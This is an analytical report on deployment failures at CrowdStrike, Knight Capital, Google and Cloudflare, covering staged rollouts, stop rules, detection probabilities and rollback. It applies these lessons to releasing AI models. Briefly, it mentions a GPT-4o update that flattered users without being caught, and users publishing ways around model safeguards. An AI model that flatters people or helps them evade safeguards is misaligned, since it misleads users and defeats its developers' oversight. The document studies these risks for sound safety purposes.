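Before July 2024, CrowdStrike decided how thoroughly to test a change by its release type. New sensor software went through several rounds of tests and a staged rollout, while new detection content went through the Content Validator and then straight to every customer. At Knight, other parts of the firm had written their own procedures, but these did not cover the order router. The SEC's order gives no sign that anyone planned this.

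### CrowdStrike's slow route and its fast one

CrowdStrike's preliminary review describes how the company tests and releases a new version of its sensor. Programmers run automated tests on new code before and after merging it into the main codebase. They test single pieces of code, then the pieces working together, then speed and behaviour under heavy load. The new sensor then goes to CrowdStrike's own staff, a practice called dogfooding, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else.

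Even then, customers don't have to install it. They can run the newest version (N) or stay one (N-1) or two (N-2) versions behind, and can choose differently for different computers. A hospital might put N on a few office machines and N-2 in its operating theatres, so that a fault has time to show up on the office machines before that version reaches the theatres.

| Step before 19 July 2024 | New sensor version | New detection content |
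|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Several kinds of automated test, and manual tests | The Content Validator |
| Use by CrowdStrike's own staff first | Yes | No |
| Early adopters | Yes | No |
| General release | After the earlier stages | To all customers "in one session" |
| Customer's choice | N, N-1 or N-2 for each group of computers | None |

A hospital that stayed two sensor versions behind as a precaution still received the new content on 19 July 2024, because its settings controlled only the sensor version and CrowdStrike sent the content to all sensors. The defective code had been in the sensor since version 7.11, released on 28 February, so staying two versions behind protected a customer only if its version was older than 7.11. Five days after the crash, CrowdStrike wrote that customers had "complete control over the deployment of the sensor". That was true, but the control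 did not extend to the content update that triggered the crash.

The fast route carried content that CrowdStrike wanted to change often. The routes didn't strictly separate code from data, since CrowdStrike ships the sensor's machine-learning models by the slow route, and a trained model consists largely of numbers.

At the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell noted that another security company, Symantec, had crashed Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007 and had then begun releasing updates incrementally. Meyers may have been right that treating content as code was not standard in the industry, but a competitor's accident 17 years earlier gave CrowdStrike good reason to go beyond the standard.

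### Knight's unlisted router

Knight's exemption covered every change to one system, its order router SMARS. If the firm had ranked its systems by the damage they could do, it would have written deployment procedures for SMARS first, since nothing stood between it and the exchanges.

Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls periodically after July 2011, but according to the SEC they never considered whether Knight needed controls on code deployment or on unused code. They also worked from an incomplete description of Knight's systems and controls, written by the compliance department. It at first omitted a trading group that produced a significant share of the firm's orders, and it omitted the market-making desk until July 2012. A firm needs to list everything that can change the behaviour of a live system and check which gate, if any, covers each item, because a list of its existing gates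 won't show which changes bypass them.

An accident in October 2011 could have prompted Knight to ask that question. Knight had run a disaster recovery test over a weekend using test data, and on Monday morning its market-making desk kept using that data to generate real price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. In response, Knight restricted the system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a disaster recovery checklist. These measures were sensible, but they all concerned the system that had just failed, and the SEC criticised Knight for reacting so narrowly. Ten months later the firm lost about 60 times as much through a different system.

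### How much escapes through a gap

Suppose a company sends a share *c* of its faulty changes through a gate, and the gate catches a share *d* of those. The gate then catches *c* × *d* of all faulty changes, and a share of 1 − *c* × *d* escapes.

Suppose a company makes 100 faulty changes and sends 60 of them through a gate that catches 95% of those. The gate catches 57 and misses three. The other 40 skip it, so 43 faulty changes reach customers. The table shows what happens if the company improves one number at a time. All figures are illustrative.

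| Coverage (*c*) | Detection (*d*) | Faulty changes that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 43% |
| 60% | 99% | 41% |
| 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 90% | 95% | 14.5% |

Better tests barely help when coverage is 60%, because even perfect tests can't catch faults in the 40 changes that skip them. Putting more changes through the tests cuts the number of faults that escape by two-thirds. A company in this position would probably gain more from widening coverage than from spending another year improving its tests. The same is true of an AI developer that tests new weights for weeks but lets system prompt edits go live the same afternoon.

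The formula assumes the fast route has no checks. That fits SMARS, but CrowdStrike's content did go through a validator. If a lighter check on the fast route catches a share *e* of the faults there, the share of all faults that escapes falls to 1 − *c* × *d* − (1 − *c*) × *e*. With 60% coverage, 95% detection and a light check that catches half, 23% escape. The value of *e* depends on the kind of fault. CrowdStrike's validator may have been very good at catching ordinary mistakes, but it could not catch a miscount in the definition it relied on.

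It is also easy to overestimate *c*, because people tend to think of the fast route as the safe one. CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 content updates a day come to about 4,000 a year. Suppose it also releases 12 sensor versions a year, and that one version in ten has a serious fault, compared with one content update in 4,000. Each update is then 400 times safer than a new sensor version. Yet the company should expect 1.2 serious faults a year from sensor versions and 1 from content updates, so a gate on sensor versions alone covers only about 55% of them.

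Coverage (*c*) and detection (*d*) are also not independent in practice. If a company improves its gate but makes it slower, engineers have more reason to classify their changes as a type that skips it. For example, if detection rises from 95% to 99% but coverage falls from 60% to 55%, the share of faulty changes that escape rises from 43% to about 46%.

### The argument from urgency

CrowdStrike had a serious reason for its fast route. Meyers testified that the threats its customers face change "sometimes minute by minute". Once the company has seen a new technique used against one customer, it can write a rule that protects all the others, which he compared to community immunity. Until they receive the rule, those customers are exposed to an attack that CrowdStrike already knows how to detect. A staged rollout prolongs that exposure, especially for the customers who receive the rule last.

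Staging also delays every update but helps only with the rare faulty one. If the last group of customers waits two hours for each of 4,000 updates a year, its waits total 8,000 hours. In return, CrowdStrike avoids a kind of accident that, to Meyers's knowledge, had happened once in more than a decade. A company also can't take back data stolen during a delay, whereas it can restart a crashed computer.

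Meyers gave no estimate of how many attacks would succeed because of a two-hour delay, but the losses from the crash can be used to calculate a break-even point. Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the crash caused $5.4 billion in losses. That is about $150,000 per update over ten years at ten updates a day. If a staged rollout would have prevented nearly all of those losses, it was worth having as long as the delay added less than $150,000 in attack damage per update across all of CrowdStrike's customers. One serious break-in can cost a large company more than that, so the case for speed is reasonable.

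But the break-even figure is an average, and a rule against an attack that is already spreading may be worth millions of dollars an hour. Neither CrowdStrike's preliminary review nor Meyers described an attack in progress that made it dangerous to delay the July update by an hour. The review gives the update's purpose as gathering "telemetry on possible novel threat techniques", meaning data about methods that attackers might be using, and Meyers spoke of "a new threat".

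Urgency is a weak defence of what CrowdStrike did, because the company exempted a whole category of changes, whether or not each one was urgent. A routine update could skip the full release process as easily as an emergency one.

In a written question after the hearing, the committee's chairman cited a Semafor article in which almost two dozen former employees claimed that CrowdStrike put speed before quality. The company denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage. An exemption of this kind could have led to the outage even if staff were careful, because the process itself sent the file to everyone.

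### Outages at Google and Cloudflare in 2025

The same gap contributed to three large outages the following year. The first was Google's on 12 June, when a policy change triggered the latent defect in its quota-checking program. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report, which explains why the crash was worldwide. Google runs a separate copy of the program in each region and updates the copies one region at a time, so that a bad version should damage only one region.

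Each region runs its own copy of the program, but all the copies use the same policy data. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google had built the system to copy any new policy to every region within seconds. A policy added on 12 June had some fields left blank by mistake. The program could not handle the blanks, and it crashed in one region after another as soon as it read them.

Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google can know that a feature flag would have caught the fault, since the fault stayed hidden in live use for two weeks. His doubt seems justified. A flag would have let Google turn the feature on in one region first, but the fault would have stayed hidden there until somebody added a policy that triggered it. Releasing the data in stages would have protected the service more directly, because the blank fields would have reached one region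 before the others. Google promised both remedies, and said it would spread such data incrementally "regardless of the business need" for speed.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two outages within three weeks. On 18 November, its network failed to deliver much of its traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a second failure lasting about 25 minutes affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

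In its account of the "Code Orange" repair programme, Cloudflare (2026) traces both outages to configuration changes that skipped the gradual release used for software. The company released new software to its own employees' traffic first, then to customers on its free plan, and then to growing shares of the rest, and could reverse a release automatically at any stage. Configuration changes went to data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. The November change was an automatic update to the machine-learning system that tells human visitors from bots. Cloudflare updated its bot detection constantly to keep up with attackers, and used the fast process for these updates. CrowdStrike would have shipped new machine-learning models with its sensor, which it released more slowly.

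The December outage is the most instructive of the three because engineers used the gradual system for an urgent change but bypassed it for a trivial one. Researchers had just disclosed a critical vulnerability in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. To protect its customers, Cloudflare wanted its firewall to examine up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers began this change on the gradual system. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off through the global configuration system, which caused the outage.

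The emergency work went through the staged release process, but a housekeeping change caused the outage. Engineers had switched off the tool with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. They followed the written procedure, and the killswitch had worked before. But nobody had ever used it on this type of rule, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare was already reviewing the configuration system because of the November outage, but had not finished the changes that it believed would have limited the damage.

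| Failure | Change that set it off | How the change spread | Did the firm stage its ordinary software releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, August 2012 | New router code, missing from one server | To a few servers at a time, over several days | This release was staged, but without a written procedure |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection content | To all customers in one session | Yes |
| Google, June 2025 | Quota policy data | To all regions within seconds | Yes |
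| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Data for bot detection | To the whole network within seconds | Yes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A setting that turned off a test tool | To the whole network within seconds | Yes |

Four of the five failures in this table began with a change that bypassed a staged rollout the company already had. The exception is Knight, which installed its new code in stages and failed anyway. Weakly staged configuration changes are therefore not the only cause of costly deployment failures.

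The four cases suggest that when a fault reaches everyone within seconds or minutes, it probably came from a change released without stages. They don't prove that configuration changes are more likely to be faulty than software, because the sample is biased toward outages large enough for the companies to explain them in public. A faulty change in a staged rollout tends to harm only a small group, and few people outside the company hear of it.

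In all four cases, the harm from the fast change also depended on a flaw in existing software. CrowdStrike's sensor had no bounds check, Google's program could not handle blank fields, and Cloudflare's code assumed that its inputs would always be valid. CrowdStrike and Google had put the flawed software through the full release process, where it worked with the data in use at the time. Customers depend on code and data working together, so a company that tests its code thoroughly but then changes the data freely is running combinations it has never tested.

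### Fast routes that keep a gate

Before the outages, Cloudflare's teams could release configuration changes in stages, but setting this up took each team a lot of work, and many did not do it. The company therefore built a tool called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors network health and reverses the change if something goes wrong. When a team finds a dangerous kind of setting, it can add the setting to Snapstone, and changes to it are then handled this way by default. Cloudflare reported on 1 May 2026 that the programme was complete. It said that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly, which implies that some still do.

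In the formula, Snapstone raises coverage. Cloudflare also worked on detection, by writing down its engineering rules and having AI reviewers check all its code against them. The company says these checks would have stopped the code behind both outages before release. That may be true, but it wrote the rules after it knew what had gone wrong. Snapstone doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular mistake.

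A company can release often and still release in stages. In one week in the spring of 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of the system that runs customers' own programs on its network. That is about seven a day, not far below CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 content updates. Each deployment went out in waves and often overlapped with the ones before and after it. Cloudflare starts with free customers and moves more slowly with the most critical groups, which leaves the most time to find a fault before it reaches the customers with the most to lose.

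CrowdStrike has left more of the decision to its customers. Since the crash, new content has gone first to the company's own systems, then to early adopters, then to general release, and customers can delay it further or refuse it. Meyers suggested early adoption for test machines and a longer wait for critical ones, and warned that those who wait will lack the latest protection. Customers, who would suffer from either an attack or a crash, can therefore weigh one risk against the other. CrowdStrike has also said it will update as often as it needs to, so by its own account it did not have to give up frequent updates.

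One congressman asked whether CrowdStrike could overrule a customer's settings if a threat was serious enough, and Meyers said no. This limit protects customers from another outage like the one on 19 July, but a customer with a long delay will wait for updates even when an attack is spreading quickly, unless somebody there changes the setting in time.

For such cases, a company can have an emergency route without exempting a whole category of change. A named person declares that a particular change can't wait, and records why. The change skips the long stages but must still pass a minimum check, such as running for a few minutes on a handful of real machines. Within a day or two, people who did not make the decision review it and complete the tests that the change skipped. The company should also count how often the route is used. If one change in five is declared an emergency, engineers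 are using the route for convenience, and coverage has fallen again.

Emergency tools need practice too, since people use them rarely and under pressure. Cloudflare has "break glass" procedures, which give certain staff extra access during a serious incident. As part of its repairs, it created backup access to 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people. The killswitch used in December was also an emergency tool, and it failed the first time someone used it on a new kind of rule.

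*The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry from The Pragmatic Engineer, argues that rolling out every configuration file gradually is a lot of work, and that nobody notices the benefit because it consists of outages that don't happen. It says the largest systems will probably have to do this work, but that it makes little sense for smaller companies because it would slow down their products. This is reasonable for a small online shop, which can harm only its own customers, but the number of employees is a poor guide to the possible damage. A small firm whose software runs inside the Windows kernel at a thousand hospitals has more need of gradual rollout than a large firm that runs a recipe website.

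Releasing data in stages can also cause faults. Hochstein wonders whether Google will one day report an outage caused by regions holding different versions of the same policy. For example, a customer might have a quota of 100 requests in one region and 200 in another for an hour, and a program that relies on the two being equal could fail. Google will have to test for that. But a temporary mismatch in quotas is a much smaller risk than a policy that can crash every region within seconds.

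## What a staged rollout can and cannot catch

A staged rollout can catch a fault only if something triggers the fault, and somebody notices it, while few people are exposed. Knight installed its new router code in stages but got no warning. CrowdStrike released its faulty file to everyone at once, though trying it first on a handful of computers would very probably have exposed the fault.

### Rings, waits and stop rules

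Engineers often call the stages rings. Under the plan that CrowdStrike published in August 2024, new detection content goes to a canary group and then to successively wider rings. After each promotion, CrowdStrike waits for a "bake-in time" and collects data from the computers that have the new content. If those computers crash, slow down or raise too many false alarms, it can roll the content back.

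The length of the wait before expanding to the next ring matters as well as the size of the ring. If a program slowly uses up memory and crashes after three days, running it on a ring of a million computers for an hour will not reveal the crash.

A company also needs a stop rule, a result that ends the rollout, and should choose it before the release, when nobody is yet tempted to explain away a bad number. Suppose the first ring has 1,000 computers, and in a normal hour an average of one stops reporting for reasons unrelated to the update. A fault that crashes 1% of computers would stop about ten more from reporting. The table compares two rules for a company that releases 11 updates a day, about CrowdStrike's rate.

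| Stop the rollout if | Chance of stopping the faulty update | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more computers go silent in an hour | 99.9% | Almost one a day |
| 5 or more computers go silent in an hour | 98.5% | About one every 25 days |

The stricter rule would be hard to justify. It catches only 1.4 percentage points more of the faults, and engineers who investigate a false alarm nearly every day will probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

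A computer that crashes every time it starts can't send an error report, so a stop rule has to count missing computers as well as reported errors. After the July crash, Microsoft had crash reports from only some of the affected machines, because it samples reports and only from customers who agree to share them. CrowdStrike can instead count how many sensors are connected. That total normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so CrowdStrike has to watch each ring separately, or it might mistake the loss of an entire 1% ring for ordinary variation.

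### The chance of seeing a fault

Let *p* be the probability that a fault appears in one trial, such as one computer running the new version for an hour. The fault stays hidden in that trial with probability 1 − *p*, and in *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault affects one computer in 100, a canary group of 100 computers has a 63% chance of showing it, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance.

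The rule of three comes from the same formula. If *n* trials show no fault, the largest *p* that would still produce that result 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, a company can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than one computer in 100. Among a million customers' computers, up to 10,000 could still crash.

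Both calculations assume that the canary group resembles the computers that will get the update later. If a fault affects only servers and the canary group contains only laptops, *p* is zero within the group, and adding more laptops won't help. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*, David Weston, who leads operating system security at Microsoft, says vendors need the right mix of machines in their rings to avoid "false assumptions about geolocation, hardware, etc."

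That advice conflicts with updating the least important computers first. A hospital can do without a test machine for a day, but that machine may not run the software used in the operating theatres, so updating it first may not reveal the faults that matter most there.

### CrowdStrike's crash with a smaller first ring

The July crash would have been very easy to catch because a computer with an affected sensor crashed at the next named-pipe event after the file loaded, so *p* was close to 1 on those machines. Even if only half the computers in a canary group had an affected sensor, a group of ten would have had a 99.9% chance of showing the crash.

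The table uses Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected devices to estimate the damage if CrowdStrike had started with a smaller, randomly chosen ring and stopped there.

| First ring | Customers' computers affected |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's own computers | None |
| 0.01% of customers' computers | About 850 |
| 1% of customers' computers | About 85,000 |
| All customers' computers, as happened | About 8.5 million |

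A 1% ring would have prevented 99% of the crashes, but 85,000 broken computers would still have been a serious accident. This is a good reason to begin with the company's own machines and then move to a ring much smaller than 1%.

CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage by stopping the rollout before the whole ring had received the file. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. If computers had crashed at a steady rate during that time, about 109,000 would have crashed each minute. In a 1% ring, it would have been about 1,100 a minute, or 11,000 in the first ten minutes. These figures are rough because the true rate was surely uneven.

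They do weaken the argument from urgency. A ten-minute wait in the first ring would probably have been enough to catch this crash, and it would have delayed protection for everyone else by far less than the two hours assumed earlier.

### Knight staged the installation but not the use

Knight began installing its new code on Friday, 27 July 2012, and the New York Stock Exchange's programme opened the following Wednesday. That left up to three trading days for a problem to appear on the first servers to get the code.

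The updated servers probably never used the new part of the code in live trading during those days. This is an inference from the SEC's order, which describes customers' orders for the programme arriving on 1 August and dates the first sign of trouble to about 8:01 that morning, when Knight's router processed some of them before the market opened. Until then, the updated servers would have handled only ordinary orders. Three days without trouble were evidence that the new code had not damaged the existing business, but *n* was zero for orders with the reused flag, so the formula gives a detection probability of zero whatever the value of *p*.

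Sending flagged orders during the installation would have been unsafe. Any server without the new code still had Power Peg, which a flagged order would have started. Because Knight had reused the flag, it had to install the new code on every server before anyone used the new feature.

With a canary group, Knight's engineers would also have been watching the wrong servers. Engineers normally monitor the servers that have received a change, but the dangerous one at Knight was the one server that had not received the new code.

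After the installation, Knight could have staged the use of the feature by first accepting programme orders from a single broker and checking that an order for 1,000 shares led to the purchase of 1,000 shares. If the router spread orders randomly across eight servers, 30 small orders would have had a 98% chance of reaching the faulty one at least once. Deliberately sending one order to each server would have been certain to reach it with only eight orders.

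Such a trial would have carried some risk. Knight lost an average of about $2.2 million on each of the 212 orders, so somebody would have had to watch the trial and stop it quickly. But a loss on one or two orders would not have threatened the firm.

Staging the installation of a change and staging its use are therefore separate precautions. Before its June 2025 outage, Google had also staged the installation of a change but not its use. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a new tool, such as one that lets a model send e-mail. If the developer installs the tool on a few servers a day but turns it on for all users at once, an installation period without incidents will provide no evidence of how the model uses the tool.

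### What CrowdStrike's customers can control now

By July 2025, CrowdStrike had built a new distribution system that moves content from ring to ring automatically, "guided by golden signals". Golden signals are a few key measures of a system's health. CrowdStrike did not say which measures it uses or what values would stop a release, so outsiders can't judge those rules.

Customers can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, and can follow a release's progress on a dashboard. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a reference page for customers who manage their settings with code, sets out the choices available in 2026. It divides content into four categories, and customers choose for each one:

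- early access, for computers that should get new content first
- general availability, with a delay of up to 72 hours if the customer wants one
- a pause, except for the category called "system critical"
- a fixed version, which stops automatic updates until the customer changes the setting.

In late November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Content Update Policies*, its guide for programmers, still listed ring assignments, delays and fixed versions.

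In July 2024, a two-hour delay in receiving updates would have spared a computer the faulty file, assuming that CrowdStrike took just as long to withdraw it. With a one-hour delay, the computer could still have received the file in the last 18 minutes before the withdrawal.

But a delay protects a customer only if others run the new content first. If every customer chose 72 hours, the early rings would contain little besides CrowdStrike's own computers, and a fault that didn't affect those computers would reach every customer three days later. Each customer has a reason to let others go first, so CrowdStrike needs enough volunteers for the early rings, with a realistic mix of machines.

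Waiting also leaves a computer without the latest protection. CrowdStrike's example of a "conservative" policy for critical systems delays system-critical content by 48 hours but does not delay the "rapid response" category.

### Microsoft's requirement for security vendors

Microsoft's 2025 announcement, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, says that under version 3.0 of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partner programme for security companies, updates to security products "must be gradual", use deployment rings and include monitoring. In the same announcement, a CrowdStrike executive said the company had met all the new standards. Microsoft's website still described the programme and its use of deployment rings in June 2026.

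The wording applies to updates in general, with no exception for data, so it is broad enough to cover a file like the one that caused the July crash. Weston told CRN that a faulty antivirus signature, which is a piece of detection data, could delete a system file and disable a computer even if the security product ran outside the kernel. Rings are therefore still needed even if products move out of the kernel, which Microsoft is also encouraging.

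About a year after the crash, Weston said that dozens of vendors met the requirements and that others were still working on them. A company that can't meet them can't be a partner and loses access to the systems Microsoft shares with partners. This gives vendors an incentive to comply, but few details are public. Microsoft's announcement gives no maximum size for the first ring and no minimum wait. The evidence that vendors comply comes from Microsoft and the vendors.

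Weston also said that with safe deployment practices, a fault will affect only a small part of the population "regardless of what the issue is". That holds only for a fault that appears quickly and visibly in the first ring, as CrowdStrike's would have, but a fault that stays hidden there will reach everyone.

### Rare faults in AI models

A staged rollout of an AI model might send 10,000 conversations to the new version before the developer decides whether to continue. The table shows how likely a fault is to appear at least once in those conversations, and how often it would occur in a product with a million conversations a day.

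| How often the fault occurs | Chance that it appears in 10,000 conversations | Cases a day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 1,000 | 99.995% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 |

The trial will almost certainly include a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations but miss one that occurs once in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault, the developer would need about three million conversations. Collecting them would take 300 days with 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 conversations a day, compared with three days after full release.

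How much a rare failure matters depends on the harm it does. One rude answer a day in a million conversations is a small problem, but one answer a day that gives someone workable instructions for a nerve agent would be a disaster, and the trial would probably not have revealed it.

The formula also gives only the chance that a fault *occurs* during the trial. If the developer's monitoring detects a share *s* of occurrences, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000 and monitoring detects only 1% of occurrences, the fault will almost certainly occur during the trial, but the developer has only about a 10% chance of detecting it.

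If no measure records the harm, *s* is zero, and a larger trial won't help. Flattery is an example, because people may enjoy it and rate the conversation highly. OpenAI tested its overly agreeable GPT-4o update on a small group of users before releasing it, and those users seemed to like it.

Many faults in models make an existing problem more frequent. Almost any model gives some wrong answers, so a single wrong answer in the trial is weak evidence about the new version. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the developer needs about 160,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a standard statistical test. CrowdStrike's fault was much easier to see because a group of Windows computers almost never crashes at once.

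### Late harms and deliberate misuse

Some harms take longer to appear than any practical wait between rings. Suppose a model writes a program with a subtle security hole, and an attacker finds the hole six months later. A week in the first ring would not have revealed it. The developer may have replaced the model by then. OpenAI, for example, updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks.

Deliberate misuse is also hard to catch, because the first ring may include nobody who intends it. Suppose one user in 100,000 is determined to get help with a serious crime. A first ring of 10,000 randomly chosen users has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. Those left out can wait for the full release. If one of them then finds and publishes a way around the safeguards, many others can use it, and the failure rate during the trial will be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

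A small ring may not limit the damage from misuse either. When an update crashes computers, a ring of 1% suffers roughly 1% of the harm. But a single person in the first ring who gets instructions for a dangerous weapon could cause most of the harm the developer feared from a full release. The developer could reduce that risk by admitting only trusted users at first, but their good behaviour would reveal even less about what others might do.

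For these harms, a developer does better to look for the fault before release than to wait for it to appear. If skilled testers can get a dangerous answer in one attempt out of 100, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding the weakness. If ordinary users run into it once in a million conversations, the same chance requires about three million conversations. Testers raise *p* by choosing their trials, as Knight could have done by sending an order to each server. But testers can do this only for dangers they have thought of, and an attacker may think of others.

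## Alarms, limits and rollback once a release goes wrong

Some faults will get past every test and every stage of a rollout. The company then has to notice the fault, stop it from doing more damage, and return the system to a safe state. Knight failed at all of these for 45 minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many customers needed days to get their computers working again.

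### Knight's 97 e-mails

On 1 August 2012, some customers sent Knight pre-market orders for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme. From about 8:01 a.m., as Knight's router processed these orders, an internal system e-mailed a group of staff. The e-mails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The SEC counted 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30.

Nobody acted on the e-mails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording may not have helped, since "disabled" could suggest that Power Peg was safely switched off. But Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, and the new release was supposed to remove it. An engineer who knew this would have had a good reason to check all eight servers, and almost an hour and a half to do it before the market opened. Staff did not use the e-mails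 after the opening either, while searching for the cause of the runaway trading.

An error message is only useful as an alarm if somebody on duty sees it and knows what to do next. Knight could have required that, in the first days of a release, any unfamiliar error naming the changed system go to the person in charge of that release. This rule would not have depended on anyone foreseeing a problem with Power Peg.

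Senior staff did see large positions building up at the opening, using PMON, Knight's risk-monitoring program. PMON showed positions but not the limits on them, so a viewer had to know each limit to recognise that Knight had exceeded it. It sent no automatic alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning.

### A $2 million limit with no automatic stop

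The unwanted shares went into Knight's "33 Account", which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Because the positions came from several sources, staff could not quickly tell what was causing the build-up.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account's gross position, which is the value of shares owned plus the value of shares sold short. But it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight's gross position was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

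The table gives estimates of how much an automatic halt would have saved Knight, assuming that the position grew at a steady rate and that Knight would have lost 7% of it, the same share it eventually lost.

| When the router stops | Gross position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| At a limit of $2 million, after about 1 second | $2 million | $140,000 |
| At a limit of $50 million, after about 20 seconds | $50 million | $3.5 million |
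| When a person stops it after 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The real rate was surely uneven, and smaller positions would have moved prices less, so the first three loss estimates are probably too high. Even so, a firm worried about false alarms could have set the limit 25 times higher and still avoided about 99% of the loss.

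Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, such a control could have stopped the router as soon as it bought the 1,001st. It would have needed its own count of the shares bought, because Power Peg no longer kept one. Knight capped the price of orders, but the cap did not apply to these 212 because they had arrived before the market opened, for the opening auction.

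One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic halts that shut down certain strategies when they exceeded limits on profit and loss. Knight had not applied such halts to the router or to the firm as a whole.

Without an automatic halt, somebody had to decide to disconnect the router, and Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to do so. They tried to find the cause while the router was still trading. Knight's pre-tax profit in 2011 averaged about $1,900 for each minute the market was open, so stopping all trading for five minutes would have cost roughly $10,000 in profit, compared with about $51 million for letting the fault run that long. On those figures, stopping was worthwhile if there was even one chance in 5,000 that the trades were a mistake. Angry customers and missed obligations would have added to the cost of stopping, but even if the total had been 100 times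 higher, a 2% chance of a mistake would have been enough to justify it.

### Why Knight's rollback made things worse

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it, which is usually a sensible response to a fault that appears just after a release. This restored the old code on all seven, and customers' orders started Power Peg there too. If the router was spreading orders evenly, the share of programme orders that set off runaway trading rose from 12.5% to 100%.

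The old code had run on all eight servers a week earlier without causing trouble, because no orders carried the flag that started Power Peg. By 1 August, orders for the new programme carried that flag, and they still did after Knight restored the old code.

Knight could have made the rollback safe by first refusing orders for the new programme. It could also have disconnected the eighth server or given it the new code, but staff would have had to know which server was at fault. They could have disconnected the whole router without knowing the cause, which would have given them time to find it.

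A rollback is safe under three conditions: the company knows that the earlier version is good, that version suits the system's current inputs, and the system can still receive it. Knight's rollback did not meet the first two.

### How CrowdStrike's customers recovered

CrowdStrike's earlier file met the first two conditions. It had worked for months, and the events that sensors had to examine had not changed. Computers that were still running could download the good file, but it was difficult to get the file to computers that crashed every time they started.

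CrowdStrike's driver loads early in Windows' start-up so that it can catch malware that also starts early. The faulty file was already on the disk, so a restarted computer had to connect to the internet and download the good file before the faulty one crashed it again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company's page of repair instructions, told customers to restart and see whether the download finished in time. It strongly recommended a network cable, which gets a computer online considerably faster than wi-fi.

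If the computer crashed again, somebody had to repair it by hand, for example by starting it from a specially prepared USB stick. Computers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. A company that kept its keys on a crashed server would have had to repair that server first. Customers with virtual servers in the cloud could attach a crashed server's disk to a working server, delete the file and put the disk back. They could also restore the crashed server from a copy saved before 04:09 UTC on 19 July, but they would lose any data written since that copy was made.

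CrowdStrike did not say how many computers needed repair by hand. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected 8.5 million computers. If half of them needed manual repair, at 15 minutes each, the work took about a million hours. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. The next day it added the faulty file to its list of known-bad files, which could recover some computers with a strong network connection.

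More than 97% of Windows sensors were online by the afternoon of 24 July in California, compared with the week before, and about 99% by 29 July. That was more than ten days after the release, about 200 times as long as CrowdStrike took to withdraw the file. CrowdStrike was counting all Windows sensors, including those that had never crashed, but Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike says most Falcon sensors now up and running* took the 97% to mean that the vast majority of *affected* sensors had recovered. If the crash had knocked out half of all sensors, 97% would mean that 94% of the crashed computers were back, but if it had knocked out a tenth, only 70% would be. The 99% figure is easier to interpret because it is within the normal weekly variation.

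In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike promised to test rollbacks as well as updates. Those tests should include computers that have already crashed, since a rollback tested only on working machines would have seemed fine in July 2024. A computer could also keep the previous file on its own disk and return to it after a failed start, so that it could recover without a network connection.

| Rollback | Is the earlier version known to be good? | Does it suit present inputs? | Can the system still receive it? |
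|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's seven updated servers | No, it contained the defective Power Peg | No, flagged orders were arriving | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, computers still running | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, computers that crashed at every start | Yes | Yes | Often only by hand |
| AI model on its developer's servers | Only for dangers the developer has tested | Not always, if other products depend on the new version | Yes |
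| AI model with published weights | Only for dangers the developer has tested | Depends on the user | Only if each user installs it |

### Returning to an earlier model

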